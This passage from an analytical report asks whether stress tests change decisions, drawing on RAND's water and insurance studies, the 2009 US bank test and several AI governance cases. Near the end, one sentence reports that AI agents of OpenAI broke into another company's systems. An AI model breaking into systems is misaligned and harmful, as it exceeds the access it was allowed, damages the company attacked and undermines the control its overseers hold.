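RAND also worked on a study of the Colorado River for the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's big dams, and the seven states that share the water. Analysts searched for the best set of measures in each of many futures. They then designed strategies that began with the measures common to most of those sets and kept the others for futures that needed them. RAND's analysts credit the work with helping rival parties agree on where the system was vulnerable and how they might adapt, which is an achievement among states that have fought over the river for a century. But the study, which the Bureau published in 2012, belongs at the "discussed" level because it was not meant to decide how to close the gap between supply and demand.

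In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100 per cent, along with 16 other uncertain inputs. It found that the law would save taxpayers money in a very wide range of cases.

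Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. It may have, since it exposed an assumption that many people found unrealistic. But Congress had already extended the law in 2005, and property owners and insurers wanted it to continue. To show that the stress test changed the decision, someone would need to find legislators who had planned to let the law lapse and changed their minds after reading the analysis.

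### The US bank test of 2009

The clearest example of a stress test changing where money went is from early 2009, during the financial crisis, when American supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, each with over $100 billion in assets. They set two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the worse one, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent in 2009 and 10.3 per cent in 2010. The banks estimated their losses, and the supervisors checked and adjusted the figures. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6 per cent on a broader measure of capital.

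The Federal Reserve published each bank's result on 7 May. It estimated that the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. Ten needed a total of $74.6 billion in additional capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. They had a month to submit a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. By November, nine of the ten had met their targets without new public money. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, received another $3.8 billion from the Treasury in December.

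The size of the effect depends on the starting date. The ten banks' shortfall was $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. By the time the results came out, they had covered about $110 billion of it with earnings and with asset sales and share conversions they had completed or agreed, so the demands account for at most the remaining $74.6 billion. The test may also have prompted some of the earlier deals, since the banks had known since February that it was coming. But rising markets might have led some banks to raise capital anyway.

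The stress test led to a lot of money being moved, but its adverse scenario was not severe enough. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, which was higher than in the scenario, though in 2010 it was lower.

### The AI cases on the same scale

The table applies the scale to AI cases from earlier sections. Three are not full stress tests. Anthropic reasoned about a future without publishing a test, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was partly reacting to chips already on sale, and Clarke and colleagues sent comments to a consultation.

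| Who examined what | What changed | Level | Who made the change | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: its draft of Plan A | It added earlier work on verification | Redrafted | The testers | The testers |
| Anthropic: its promise to pause, if rivals carried on | It removed the promise | Different option | The company itself | Anthropic; both versions are public |
| BIS: its chip limits, if buyers combined small chips | It added a limit on performance density | Law | The officials who wrote the rule | BIS; the text of the rule |
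| Clarke and colleagues: the EU AI Act proposal | The final Act covers general-purpose models | Law, but the cause is unclear | EU legislators | The text of the Act |
| Chilson: SB 1047 | Legislators amended the bill | No link shown | Legislators | Chilson describes the amendments but not as his doing |
| RAND: a US response to rogue AI | Players listed missing capabilities | Discussed | Nobody yet | RAND |
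| Poudyal: five universities' AI rules | The study identified gaps | Discussed, at most | Nobody yet | Poudyal |

In the first three rows, people changed their own plans. This is the easiest kind of change to bring about, because whoever finds the fault can also fix it. Such changes can matter a great deal if the plan belongs to a regulator or a leading AI company, but much less if it belongs to a think tank and no government has adopted it.

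Anthropic's case also shows that a high place on the scale does not mean a change was good, since removing the promise left people with less protection against a race between careless companies.

In the other four rows, an outsider examined someone else's plan. The AI Act changed most, but ChatGPT was released between the warnings and the final text, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed. None of the seven cases shows an outside stress test leading officials or an AI company to change course. But seven published cases can't show how common such changes are, because a ministry that drops a bad clause after a workshop may leave no public record. Real incidents have a clearer effect. For example, OpenAI stopped large parts of its research in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems.

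### What the effective tests had in common

The water agency and the bank supervisors both had the authority to act on what they found. Such authority is rarer when a decision involves more than one agency. The European Environment Agency notes that governments have many competing aims and divide their work among departments, so a public exercise often lacks a single client. The Colorado study had this problem because seven states and a federal agency all had to agree. An AI law may involve ministries for technology, defence and justice, and a test commissioned by one of them can stall because another controls the clause that failed the test.

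Timing also seems to matter. Water agencies revise their long-range plans every few years, so they can use a new finding in the next revision, and Congress had to make a decision on terrorism insurance. By contrast, Chilson published after legislators had already made the amendments he welcomed, and RAND's crisis games were not tied to any decision that officials were about to make.

Unlike the other tests, the bank test required any bank that fell short to raise a specified sum by a specified date. But consequences alone are not enough. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also faced a legally binding test, but it was so mild that they kept passing until shortly before they collapsed. To work, the 2009 bank test also needed a scenario severe enough that some banks would fail and a source of money for those that did.

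Voluntary tests also need a workable remedy. Hodgkinson and Wright found in 2002 that managers may reject scenarios that reveal a threat they can't act on. The water agency could recycle and store more water. A developer that learns its safety plan fails if alignment is hard and time is short has no ready remedy, and may dispute the scenario instead. Testers who bring at least one feasible response are probably more likely to be heard.

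These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that differ in many ways, so they can't show whether the bank test would have worked without publication, or whether the water agency would have listened to a consultant with a simpler method.

### Who writes the case studies

RAND developed Robust Decision Making, ran the water workshops, surveyed the participants and wrote the accounts of what followed. In a brief on the project, RAND says the analysis "has proved very helpful" to the agency.

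*Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a systematic review, criticises the scenario planning literature for relying on practitioners' often biased accounts of their own work. It calls the research "Populist Science", useful in practice but weak in theory and method. Oliver (2023) describes doubts in the literature about whether scenario work gets implemented, and answers them partly by reflecting on two of his own projects.

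Practitioners took part in the stress tests, so their accounts are often the only detailed ones. Some include unflattering findings, such as the participants' view that RAND's scenarios were hard to explain. Claims that an outsider can check, such as whether Bank of America raised its capital, are more trustworthy than claims about why a water manager preferred one plan to another, which only the people involved know.

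A government could measure how often stress tests change decisions by listing every test its departments start in a year and the option each department prefers at the start. A year later, a national audit office could place every test on the scale, including those that changed nothing.
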